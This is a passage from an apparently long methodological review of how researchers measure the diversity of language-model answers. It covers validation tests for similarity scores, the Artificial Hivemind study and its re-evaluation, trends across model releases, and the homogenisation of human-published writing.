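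These results cannot settle the dispute, because the judges were much larger models than the classifier and had a definition for each type of task, which the classifier lacked. The results don't include a test of the same judges using only the general definition. If the judges did equally well that way, the separate definitions would be unnecessary.

A researcher tracking change can use a different similarity function for each type of question, provided that each function stays the same from one date to the next. The main argument for a single function is that its scores mean the same thing for every question, whereas two effective strategies for a sum are hard to compare with two effective viewpoints on a law. This matters less for tracking change because, at *q* = 1, a 20 percent fall in one topic's score lowers the within-topic diversity by the same proportion whether that score started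 at 2 or at 20.

The purpose of the study should also guide the choice. Estève and colleagues argue that researchers should say why they value diversity before they choose a measure. For answers about closing a city centre to cars, a researcher worried about political influence would mainly track positions, while one worried about the city's ability to solve its traffic problems would care more about the range of reasons and proposals.

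Task-specific functions also require classifying every question. Commercial models put 82 to 86 percent of Jain and colleagues' prompts in the right category, but two smaller open models were right for only 56 and 46 percent. These errors would add noise to the score for conversation logs. With a prompt panel, people can classify the questions by hand before collecting any answers.

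## Checking that a change in the score is a change in the text

A diversity score can fall because a new release writes longer answers or because someone updated the embedding model. It can also stay level while more people get the same idea from chatbots. Before using a score to track chatbots, researchers can test it on answers whose variety they control and compare the results with people's judgements.

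### Planting a known loss of variety

One test starts with varied answers to a question and replaces a growing share of them with paraphrases of a single answer. A usable score should fall as that share grows, and the test shows by how much and at which orders. Nielsen and colleagues ran much the same test with copies of artificial genomes.

Suppose 100 answers each give a different idea. Any two ideas have a similarity of 0.70, and paraphrases of the planted answer have a similarity of 0.90 to one another. The table gives the Leinster-Cobbold index, first with these similarities and then after rescaling them so that 0.70 becomes 0:

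| Answers replaced | Unadjusted, q = 1 | Rescaled, q = 0 | Rescaled, q = 1 | Rescaled, q = 2 | Rescaled, q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.42 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.42 | 91.4 | 82.3 | 62.5 | 14.3 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 51.5 | 17.2 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 1.11 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Without rescaling, the index falls by only 6 percent when half of the answers give the same idea. The Vendi score at *q* = 1 does better on the same similarities, falling by about 35 percent, from 7.2 to 4.7. After rescaling, the high orders are most sensitive to the spread of one answer, while the value at *q* = 0 falls roughly in line with the number of ideas lost.

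To imitate narrowing, the researcher should plant paraphrases of the most common answer. If 80 of the 100 answers already compare time to a river, adding answers that compare it to a thief makes the collection more varied at first, and a good score should rise. Someone should also check that the paraphrases keep the idea. Exact copies would make the test too easy, because almost any measure detects them.

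Some changes, such as rewording each answer separately or turning its paragraphs into bullet points, should not affect a content score. Splitting one date's answers into two random halves shows how much the score varies by chance. If the halves often differ by 6 percent, the unadjusted index in the table could not reliably detect even the loss of half the ideas.

### Agreement with people

A score that passes these tests may still not match what readers count as variety. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) had crowd workers write sets of responses with either high or low variety of content, then tested how well different measures separated the two kinds of set. Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings did best among the automatic measures, but human raters did better. All the measures based on neural networks did worse on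 sets where variety of form did not indicate variety of content, so part of their apparent sensitivity to content had come from form.

Most newer tests use pairs of answers. In Qiu and colleagues' test, people's ratings of overall similarity depended mainly on meaning. The ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with meaning after controlling for form, and 0.33 with form after controlling for meaning, so a score based on content alone misses some of what readers notice. Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well cosine similarity identifies shared ideas, using labels from a language model rather than from people. Given one pair of answers with the same idea and one with different ideas, cosine similarity was higher for the pair with the same idea about 73 percent of the time.

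A judge that is highly accurate on pairs can still produce an inaccurate score for a collection. Suppose 100 answers contain 100 different ideas and a judge wrongly matches 5 percent of the pairs. Each answer then matches itself and about five others, which reduces the Leinster-Cobbold index from 100 to 16.8. If a later set of 100 answers contains only 20 equally common ideas and the judge still gets 95 percent of pairs right, the index is about 10.5. The measured index would fall by only 38 percent even though the number of ideas fell by 80 percent.

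Researchers should therefore also validate the score on whole sets, for example by showing people ten answers from each of two releases and asking which set is more varied. People will not always agree. When Jiang and colleagues asked participants how many reasonable answers a question had, one of the three replies for one question was "fewer than 3" and the other two were "more than 20". Their dataset also contains 31,250 human ratings of answers, but those concern quality and preference, so they cannot validate a measure of similarity.

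### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues' study shows how much depends on the reference. The researchers use "Artificial Hivemind" to mean both that one model repeats itself and that different models give similar answers. The study won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference (University of Washington, *Allen School researchers earn NeurIPS Best Paper Award for Artificial Hivemind effect*, 2026).

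In their main example, they asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. They plotted the embeddings of the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

They also found that the 50 most similar answers to each question came from about eight models on average. To check whether the similarity depended on a question's wording, they had a model reword each of 30 questions in four ways. Answers to the original wording had an average similarity of 0.82 to one another and 0.78 to answers to the rewordings, so the wording made little difference.

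The only baseline for the similarity scores was pairs of answers to unrelated questions. Any two sensible answers to the same question would easily be more alike than those.

### A stricter reference

In their September 2026 re-evaluation, Schaeffer and colleagues based their stricter reference, a median similarity of about 0.7, on pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question. They found these pairs in two ways, which gave similar results. For 50 questions, they grouped the original study's answers by their embeddings. For 15 questions, they had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of 100 answers per question. The first method is partly circular because it uses embeddings to check embeddings, so the second is better evidence.

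The reference varied greatly from question to question. With the first method, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.90, and for 11 of the 50 questions it was above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. A tracking study therefore needs a separate reference for each question.

All these pairs came from models, so a style common to all models may have raised the reference. Measuring how much would require people's answers to the same questions.

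The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret. It would be 1 if each model's answers were entirely distinct and about 22 if the answers were thoroughly mixed. Eight is closer to the value for distinct answers, but nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 independent human writers.

Web search is another possible reference. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that chatbots expose people to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search. That comparison suits a study of what people lose by switching from search to chatbots, but it is less suitable for judging whether a chatbot is unusually repetitive. Search results combine the work of many authors, so one person's answers might look narrow beside them too.

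### Twelve topics and 750 relabelled answers

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 mostly newer models for metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times each. Time turned out to be one of the least varied topics. The results for five of the topics were:

| Topic | Average similarity within a model | Share of most common idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 0.85 | 72% | 1.57 |
| Time | 0.85 | 68% | 1.63 |
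| Friendship | 0.81 | 36% | 2.84 |
| Food | 0.74 | 24% | 4.33 |
| Nature | 0.79 | 23% | 4.90 |

The last two columns come from labels that Claude Fable 5 gave to 100 answers per topic. They leave out ideas with fewer than 10 answers, so they understate the variety. Rankings of the 12 topics by embeddings and by ideas had correlations of 0.57 to 0.69. This agreement is useful, but the two measures are far from interchangeable.

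One of their measures, effective rank, ranked time among the most varied topics. Effective rank is essentially a Vendi score at *q* = 1, calculated after subtracting the average embedding from every answer. The subtraction removes much of what the river answers have in common and leaves their small differences, which makes the measure unsuitable for detecting a stock answer.

To test the claim of two clusters, Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 record what each of the 750 answers about time compared time to. The model started from 15 hand-labelled answers and added categories as it read. Merging synonyms left 37 categories. Among the answers that gave a single metaphor, 85 percent used a river and 4 percent a weaver. The same procedure, applied to 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, gave 90 percent for a river and 3 percent for weaving.

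In a check, a second run of the labelling model, which saw only the answers, matched the first run's labels for 100 of 100 new answers and 96 of 100 original ones. Two runs of one model may make the same mistakes, but anyone can compare these labels with the text. Automatic clustering gives weaker evidence. Three methods found between 4 and 52 groups per topic, and deliberately coarse settings did produce two groups in the original answers.

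The claim of two clusters therefore fails, but the correction makes the answers look more uniform. They have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones.

### The dispute over sampling

Jiang and colleagues also tried to increase variety with min-p sampling, which discards tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Even at a temperature of 2, 61 percent of answer pairs scored above 0.8. They concluded that the problem needed more general solutions in training.

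Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p's failure is weak evidence about other sampling methods, and that the study tested no change to training. Schaeffer and two co-authors had also reanalysed human ratings collected by min-p's developers and found no gain in diversity over standard sampling. If min-p does not increase variety in general, its failure here is unsurprising.

They then showed that rewording the request can raise the scores. The most effective version told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Averaged over the 12 topics, the effective rank of all the models' answers nearly tripled, from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, while the share of answers that fitted no common idea roughly doubled, from 20 percent to about 40. Some of those answers may contain new ideas, but the labels cannot show how many.

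The average distances imply a smaller change, from a Leinster-Cobbold index at *q* = 2 of about 1.5 before the rewording to 1.8 after it. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure the quality of the metaphors. Their experiment shows that prompts can change the scores, which weakens the case for relying on training, but it does not show that prompts solve the problem.

### Which claims survive

Jiang and colleagues shared their data for the re-evaluation but don't seem to have published a direct reply. A revised version of their paper softens some of the disputed wording but doesn't cite the re-evaluation, so the criticism may not have prompted the changes. They acknowledge in the paper that the division into rivers and weavers may oversimplify, and that embeddings may miss some creative variation.

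The finding that models repeat themselves holds up best. Schaeffer and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.805 among one model's answers, which is consistent with the original result, though much of that similarity arises because the answers address the same question.

The embeddings are weaker evidence of similarity between models, because the lowest original averages are about the same as the reference for different ideas. The metaphor labels are more convincing, because if 90 percent of the answers from 43 models use a river metaphor, the models cannot differ much on that question. But answers about time are unusually uniform, so other topics are unlikely to show as much agreement.

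The claim that only training can fix the problem remains unproven. Testing the broader worry that chatbots will narrow human creativity requires a comparison with people, which Wenger and Kenett made but the Hivemind study did not.

### What to keep fixed between dates

A comparison over time can avoid some of these problems, because a high baseline matters less if it is the same on both dates. That requires keeping the rest of the measurement constant:

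| Condition | How to keep it fixed |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Use the same wording and the same mix of topics |
| Sampling settings | Use the same temperature, token cut-offs, reasoning mode and instructions |
| Sample | Collect equally many answers per question and apply the same rules for discarding bad ones |
| Answer length | Compare answers of similar length, and report any change in length separately |
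| Embedding model | Keep the texts and embed those from every date with one version |
| Judge | Rejudge the texts from every date with one version and one set of instructions |

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for a metaphor "involving" time instead of "about" time, the effective rank of the pooled answers rose by about 4. By then, providers had withdrawn two of the 15 models, so the researchers compared only the 13 that were available both times. A tracking study should do the same, or a change in the list of models could look like a change in their answers.

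Rerunning even the same embedding model can give slightly different results. Schaeffer and colleagues saw similarities shift by up to 0.016. If every pair shifted that far in the same direction, average similarity would change as much as it would from replacing 29 of the 100 answers in the planted example.

Fixed settings can also hide a change that users experience, such as a provider lowering its default temperature. A second set of answers collected at the default settings would show it.

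### How certain a change is

Researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling. Qiu and colleagues drew a new set of questions at random from their 279, allowing repeats, and recalculated the change between years. They did this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results. Each draw used the same questions for every model and year, which largely cancelled out differences in how open-ended the questions were. An 8 percent change in how much models differed in their use of headings could have been chance, but a 1.2 percent change in word overlap was statistically distinguishable from zero.

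Collecting more answers per question cannot remove the uncertainty from having few questions or few models. With *Q* questions, *M* models and *R* answers from each model to each question, the standard error of an average change is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_Q^2}{Q} + \frac{s_M^2}{M} + \frac{s_A^2}{QMR}}$$

Here $s_Q$ and $s_M$ are the spreads of the true change across questions and models, and $s_A$ is the random variation from individual answers. The formula leaves out cases where a particular model changes only on particular questions.

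Suppose the spread is 20 percentage points across questions, 10 across models and 30 across answers to the same question from the same model. A study with 100 questions, 5 models and 50 answers per model to each question has a standard error of 4.9 points. Doubling the number of answers leaves it at 4.9, while using 20 models reduces it to 3.0.

A single model can also dominate a pooled score. Among the 2,150 original answers about time, the effective number of metaphors was 7.11 with all 43 models and 2.05 without Qwen's QwQ-32B-Preview, which answered with long lists. Recalculating the score with each model left out in turn would show whether one model has this effect.

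A study that makes a claim about language models in general should treat its models as a random sample, and its uncertainty estimate should account for the choice of models. But if a study covers nearly all the chatbots people use and weights them by use, there are few other models to generalise to, and the choice of questions matters more.

Resampling answers with replacement creates exact duplicates, which lower the diversity score. If 50 answers are completely different, a resample of 50 contains only about 32 of them, and the Hill number at *q* = 2 falls from 50 to about 25. Researchers can instead draw smaller subsets without replacement, or leave out the pairs that match an answer with its own copy. Pooled scores have the same problem when a resample includes a model twice. Resampling questions avoids it if the researcher scores each question separately before averaging.

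## What measurements over time have found

Researchers have compared successive releases of language models in several ways, and their results conflict. One large study found that answers from different companies' models had become more alike. Another found that the claims within a single model's answers had become more varied. Studies of the text that people publish have also produced conflicting results.

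### Creative answers from different companies

The evidence for convergence comes from Patel and colleagues, who gave their 68 models the Alternate Uses Task and the 100 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat. The Alternate Uses Task is a psychology test that asks for original uses of a common object, such as a shoe. The researchers embedded the answers with MiniLM, treating each list of uses as one text, and measured the cosine distance between models. They compared only models from different companies because those from the same company may share training data or design.

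The models came out in 27 months, which the researchers sorted into nine groups of three, comparing models only within a group. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On Infinity-Chat, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly among releases from 2025 onwards. The inverse of the average similarity gives the effective number of answers for a large pool. This number fell from 2.0 to less than 1.7 on the Alternate Uses Task, but only from 1.52 to 1.47 on Infinity-Chat, where the requests are more realistic.

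Because some companies released far more models than others, the researchers fitted the trend 1,000 times, each time with one randomly chosen model per company in each group. The slope was negative every time for both sets of requests, so the result does not depend on which model represents a company. It could still depend on the requests, which stayed the same throughout and included only ten objects. The earliest groups contained few models and had the most influence on the fitted lines.

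With one answer per model, the study also cannot show whether models have moved towards one another or have each become more repetitive. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the average embeddings of two models' possible answers to a request, with every embedding scaled to length 1. The expected similarity between their answers is

$$m_A \cdot m_B = |m_A|\,|m_B|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two averages. The square of $|m_A|$ is the average similarity between two answers from model A, so it grows as that model repeats itself more. Suppose $\cos\theta$ stays at 0.8 while the average similarity within each model rises from 0.64 to 0.81. The similarity between the models then rises from 0.51 to 0.65, although the angle between their average answers has not changed.

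### Claims within one model

Wright and colleagues measured the variety within each model's answers for 27 models released from late 2022 to August 2025. The models came from four families (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen). They grouped claims that entail each other and calculated the Hill-Shannon diversity for each topic at equal coverage.

Diversity rose over successive releases in every model family except Qwen, and for most model sizes. The largest gains between generations came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o. GPT-5 had the highest average of any model, at 2,621 effective claims per topic, but the top 40 Google results for the same topics averaged 3,110, or 19 percent more. The true gap is probably wider, because the search results had much lower coverage than the models' answers and so had more claims still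 to be found.

Giving a model search results to draw on, a method called retrieval, made its claims more varied. In a statistical model of all the systems, the average score was 940 without retrieval and about 656 higher with it. Topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than those from most other countries in the study. Across countries, the gain correlated with the variety of the search results (0.73). The researchers searched from the United States, which may explain part of the pattern. They warn that the benefit could disappear if language models come to write most of the pages that searches return.

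Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones scored about 24 percent higher and large ones about 20 percent lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so return to the same material. Small models may also make more mistakes, which would raise their scores because the method does not check whether claims are true. Two different false dates for a battle, for example, add as much variety as two different facts about it.

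The rise over time is similarly ambiguous because the comparison capped answers at 2,100 tokens but did not otherwise control for length. If newer models write longer answers, they may include more obscure details. Readers would receive those extra claims, but someone who wanted only a short answer might see no more variety than before.

### Why the results differ

The two studies measured different things:

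| | Patel and colleagues | Wright and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | March 2023 to July 2026 | Late 2022 to August 2025 |
| Requests | Creative and other open-ended requests | Requests for information about 155 topics |
| Unit | Whole answer | Single claim |
| Similarity | A matter of degree, from embeddings | All or nothing, from entailment |
| Comparison | Between companies' models | Within one model |
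| Variety over time | Fell | Rose, except in Qwen |

Both results can be true, because each model's answers can become more varied while different models' answers become more alike, as happened with Ana's and Ben's dinner ideas.

The choice of measure explains part of the conflict. Wright and colleagues recalculated the variety of their original answers using mean cosine similarity, again with MiniLM. Most of the upward trend disappeared, along with the effects of retrieval and model size. Scores were mostly flat, and only GPT-5 and the first version of Gemma stood out. MiniLM's limit of 256 tokens may have contributed, since it would have cut off most of a long answer.

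However, the recalculated trend was flat rather than downward, so the measure alone cannot explain why Patel and colleagues found a decline. The rest must come from other differences, such as the requests, the comparison between companies or the later releases.

Qiu and colleagues provide the most direct test of the decline, because they collected repeated answers and used several measures. They tested one model per year from 2024 to 2026 from each of five families with downloadable weights (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite). Each model answered the same 279 requests at least 30 times. The distance between models fell when the researchers embedded whole answers, as in Patel and colleagues' study, but rose when they matched answers sentence by sentence.

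The researchers calculated 25 measures covering content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. Differences between a model's own answers shrank on 17 of the 22 measures that changed by more than chance. Differences between models grew on 14 of 21. The researchers conclude that each model's answers have become more alike, but that models have not become more like one another. The tally counts punctuation and headings as heavily as content, so it does not show that the models' ideas have moved apart. The study also covered only five model families, which did not include GPT, Claude and Gemini, the ones most people use.

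Qiu and colleagues found that models increasingly repeat themselves, which seems to contradict Wright and colleagues. But Qiu and colleagues repeated identical requests, while Wright and colleagues asked about each topic in 200 different ways, such as requesting an essay. A newer model that follows instructions more closely could vary its answers more across different kinds of request, yet give more uniform answers to the same request. Neither study tests this explanation.

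Answer length could also have affected the decline that Patel and colleagues found. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to several lengths between 10 and 150 words. With the embedding model BGE, mean similarity rose from 0.45 at ten words to 0.61 at 150, although the authors and topics were the same. With another model, mpnet, it stayed between about 0.13 and 0.15. Liu and Shu did not test MiniLM, so it is unclear how much length matters for Patel and colleagues' figures. The entire change Patel and colleagues found on Infinity-Chat was about 0.02, so even a slight sensitivity to length could produce it. They propose repeating the analysis with limits on answer length.

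### One-word answers

Parikh's census of one-word answers avoids both problems, since it uses no embeddings and all the answers have the same length. It scores how unusual each model's answers are among those of the other models. If the other models gave answer *a* a total of $n_a$ times, out of *N* answers of *V* different kinds, the surprisal of that answer is

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n_a + 1}{N + V}$$

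An answer scores about 1 bit if half of the other models' answers match it, and about 2 bits if a quarter do. A model's score is the average over all its answers. A low score means its answers usually match those of the other models.

Parikh examined 58 models from six companies in order of release. Later models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.27. But the later releases included many small, fast models, which may behave differently from a company's largest ones. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large with large, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance.

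The trend also differed by company. OpenAI's models fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so the later model's answers were typically almost twice as common among the other models. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also became more conventional. Claude models did too at first, falling from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest score of all 105 models. Later releases partly reversed the fall, scoring 1.76 for Claude Fable 5 and 1.98 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, although Fable 5.1 scored only 1.30. When Parikh leaves out Claude, the downward trend is clear even among models of similar size, but Parikh decided to leave it out after seeing the results.

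These scores compare old models with a pool that contains many recent ones, which could make the recent ones look more conventional than they are. Parikh checked this by weighting three release periods equally in the pool, and the ranking of models hardly changed. A more basic limitation is that surprisal measures agreement with other models rather than variety, so a chatbot that always gives the same unusual answer scores high.

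The differences between releases are small compared with the gap between models and people. Parikh counted each model's most frequent answer as its one vote in each of the 14 categories with full data from people. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the American students.

### Tracing sameness to the base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the preferences behind chatbots' sameness come from the base model, and that later training reveals and strengthens them. If so, developers may find it harder to reduce the sameness from one release to the next than if later training created most of it.

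One study began with four open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. After the first stage, which trains the base model on example conversations, the average similarity among a model's answers was already above 0.7 for most of the 100 Infinity-Chat requests. Later stages, which reward preferred or correct answers, raised it only modestly. The requests that produced uniform answers at the end were nearly always the same ones that had done so after the first stage.

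To find out what the example conversations contribute, the researchers trained a Llama base model on about 1,000 of them. These included 30 metaphors, but none about the five topics they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The trained model still favoured one image for four of the five topics. It had learned the form of a metaphor from the examples, but the images it favoured probably came from the base model.

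The researchers then added one metaphor for each test topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the model's most common image for that topic, the image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of later answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1 to 12 percent. Food images, such as time as a sandwich, did not carry over into later answers at all.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that training on examples can amplify sameness but not introduce it. Their results suggest a weaker conclusion, because the model learned an implausible food metaphor for time when the training set repeated it five to seven times. Commercial training sets are also far larger, and the experiment covered only one small model.

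Base models can show the same preferences without further training. When asked to complete a plain sentence about time, the Llama base model produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help" before the sentence, 87 percent of its metaphors used a river. An OLMo base model given the same opening used a thief 85 percent of the time. The web pages used to train these models may already have contained chatbot answers, so the sameness could have come from earlier chatbots, but they did not examine the training text.

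Parikh's results support part of this account. When given a shortlist of about six common answers per category, base models already ranked the most popular one first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. Training on examples did not raise that share. However, when asked to pick a word 199 times, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never chose "serendipity". After the first stage of training, it chose "serendipity" in 14 percent of attempts, more often than any other word. The next two stages reduced this to 7 and then 2 percent.

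Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model also show that later training can make a large difference. Both descend from the same base model, but the earlier one scored 1.61 bits in Parikh's census and the later one 3.23. The gap narrowed to about half a bit at temperature zero, so most of it came from the later version sampling more widely rather than from different favourites.

*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) compares training stages using Vendi scores, which are similarity-weighted, for about 26,000 answers from Qwen, OLMo and Nemotron models. Base models gave the most varied answers, and models trained to follow instructions gave less varied ones. Further training with rewards for correct answers partly restored the variety in Qwen but hardly changed it in OLMo.

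*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares OLMo's output with its training text, using a diversity score based on the same eigenvalue entropy as the Vendi score. The training text scored 310. The model's output scored 288 with ordinary random sampling, 281 when unlikely tokens were discarded, and 246 when the most likely token was always chosen. Switching from ordinary sampling to always choosing the most likely token therefore lowered the score by 42 points, more than the 22-point gap between the training text and ordinary sampling.

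### Similarity-weighted scores and dates of use

None of the four studies of successive chatbot releases reports a Leinster-Cobbold index or a Vendi score. Patel and colleagues come closest, because their mean distances convert into the Leinster-Cobbold index at *q* = 2. Wright and colleagues' Hill-Shannon diversity reflects how common each claim is but treats partly overlapping claims as wholly different. Parikh matches words exactly, and Qiu and colleagues report average distances for each measure separately. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi used the Leinster-Cobbold index to compare pictures, not text, across releases of OpenAI's image models.

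*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) used the Vendi score to track text over 1,000 rounds of conversation between language models. The normalised score fell from 0.716 early in the conversations to 0.696 late in them, measured on equal amounts of text. The fall is small but larger than chance would explain. The models kept reading each other's messages, which is not how most people use a chatbot.

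All four release studies order models by when they came out rather than by when people used them. A company may keep an old model available for years or move most of its users to a new one overnight. Patel and colleagues use release dates as a stand-in for progress in model development and warn against treating time as the cause of a trend. About half of their models have downloadable weights, and each company counts equally, however many people use its models. The decline in variety they found could therefore have occurred even if the answers people received stayed as varied or became more so.

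Only Parikh's repeat of 31 requests after three months, which found no change beyond chance, measured the same models on two dates.

### Text that people publish

People's published writing has real dates, but it reflects chatbots' influence along with everything else that affects how people write. Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts. About 778,000 of them formed monthly series starting in January 2018: stories from a Reddit writing forum, local news articles from Patch, and summaries of computer science papers from the preprint site arXiv.

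For each text, the researchers measured vocabulary and grammar in five ways, such as the share of distinct words and the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated how much these measures varied among texts published in the same month. A fall in this variance means the texts have become more alike in complexity, but not necessarily in their opinions or plots.

To look for a change when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, they fitted the model

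$$\text{variance} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{time} + \beta_2\,\text{onset} + \beta_3\,\text{post}$$

Here *onset* is 0 before the launch and 1 afterwards, and *post* is the time since the launch. The coefficient $\beta_2$ therefore measures a sudden jump, and $\beta_3$ a change in the slope:

| | Trend before launch | Jump at launch | Change in slope after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv summaries | Falling | None detected | Downward |
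| Reddit stories | None detected | None detected | Downward |
| Patch articles | Rising slightly | Large fall | Downward |

All three series turned downwards or fell faster after the launch. The arXiv series was already falling, and its decline became almost three times as steep. Patch had only a year of data after the launch, and the evidence for its change in slope was weak.

The researchers also used a program called Binoculars to estimate the share of texts that AI had written. They used a Granger causality test to check whether adding that share to past variance improved predictions of later variance. It did for arXiv, with lags of up to five months, and for Reddit, with lags of up to 20 months, but not for Patch. The Reddit result warrants caution because the test estimated 41 coefficients from about 62 months of data.

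A Granger test can show that AI use predicted the fall, but not that it caused it. The same result could appear if a forum attracted new members who wrote more uniformly and also used chatbots more. The study had no comparison group of similar writers without access to chatbots. Binoculars is also less reliable for text that a person wrote and a chatbot edited, and people probably often use chatbots this way.

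The experiment in which models polished human texts provides better evidence of cause because the researchers could compare each text with its rewritten version. Variance usually fell, but it rose by 23 percent when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of arXiv summaries. The models rewrote every text in the experiment, whereas only some people in a real community use a chatbot.

When chatbots rewrite only some of the texts in a collection, variance can rise instead of falling. Suppose the complexity of human texts has a variance of 1, while the complexity of rewritten texts has a variance of 0.7 and an average one unit higher. If a fifth of the texts are rewritten, the overall variance rises to 1.10 because the collection mixes two styles. If nine tenths are rewritten, it falls to 0.82. The experiment therefore shows that chatbots can make writing more uniform, but it cannot establish how much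 of the decline on Reddit or arXiv they caused.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction and disputes the claim that language models reduce linguistic diversity. Vocabulary became richer after the models arrived, and one measure rose 18.9 percent after adjusting for length. But this is variety within each paper, whereas Sourati and colleagues measured differences between texts. They also found a rise in average complexity, but its variance fell. Some phrasing in the conference papers did become more alike, as they shared about a tenth more four-word phrases from 2021 to 2025 than in the preceding decade. The variation in sentence length did not change.

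*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) tracks code submitted to contests on the data science site Kaggle, partly with effective rank, a measure closely related to the Vendi score. The code became more alike in syntax but not necessarily in meaning. The change was greatest in routine parts of a program, which people are unlikely to specify when they ask an AI assistant for help. It also appeared among contestants who had entered before ChatGPT's release, so new participants do not explain it.

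A change that begins around the launch of ChatGPT may have other causes. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) finds that the novelty of article summaries fell more after 2022 for authors at institutions in countries where English is not the main language. Their summaries had been more novel before, so the gap between them and other authors narrowed. The paper does not attribute this to language models, because it has no measure of who used them and because topics and editorial decisions, among other things, changed in the same years.

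Liu and Shu found an error of this kind in Liu's own earlier work on two political forums on Reddit. The earlier study had reported that conservatives' comments became more alike after ChatGPT's launch, relative to their previous trend, while liberals' comments changed much less. But conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. The embedding model gave shorter comments lower similarity scores, so similarity fell while the comments were getting shorter and levelled off when they stopped. In the statistical analysis, this levelling off appeared as an effect that began after the launch.

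To test this explanation, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any month and either group. The replacements had no connection to the original topics or authors, yet they reproduced 81 percent of the difference between the groups. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer distinguishable from chance. The corrected scores did show the two political camps becoming more alike between 2019 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed.
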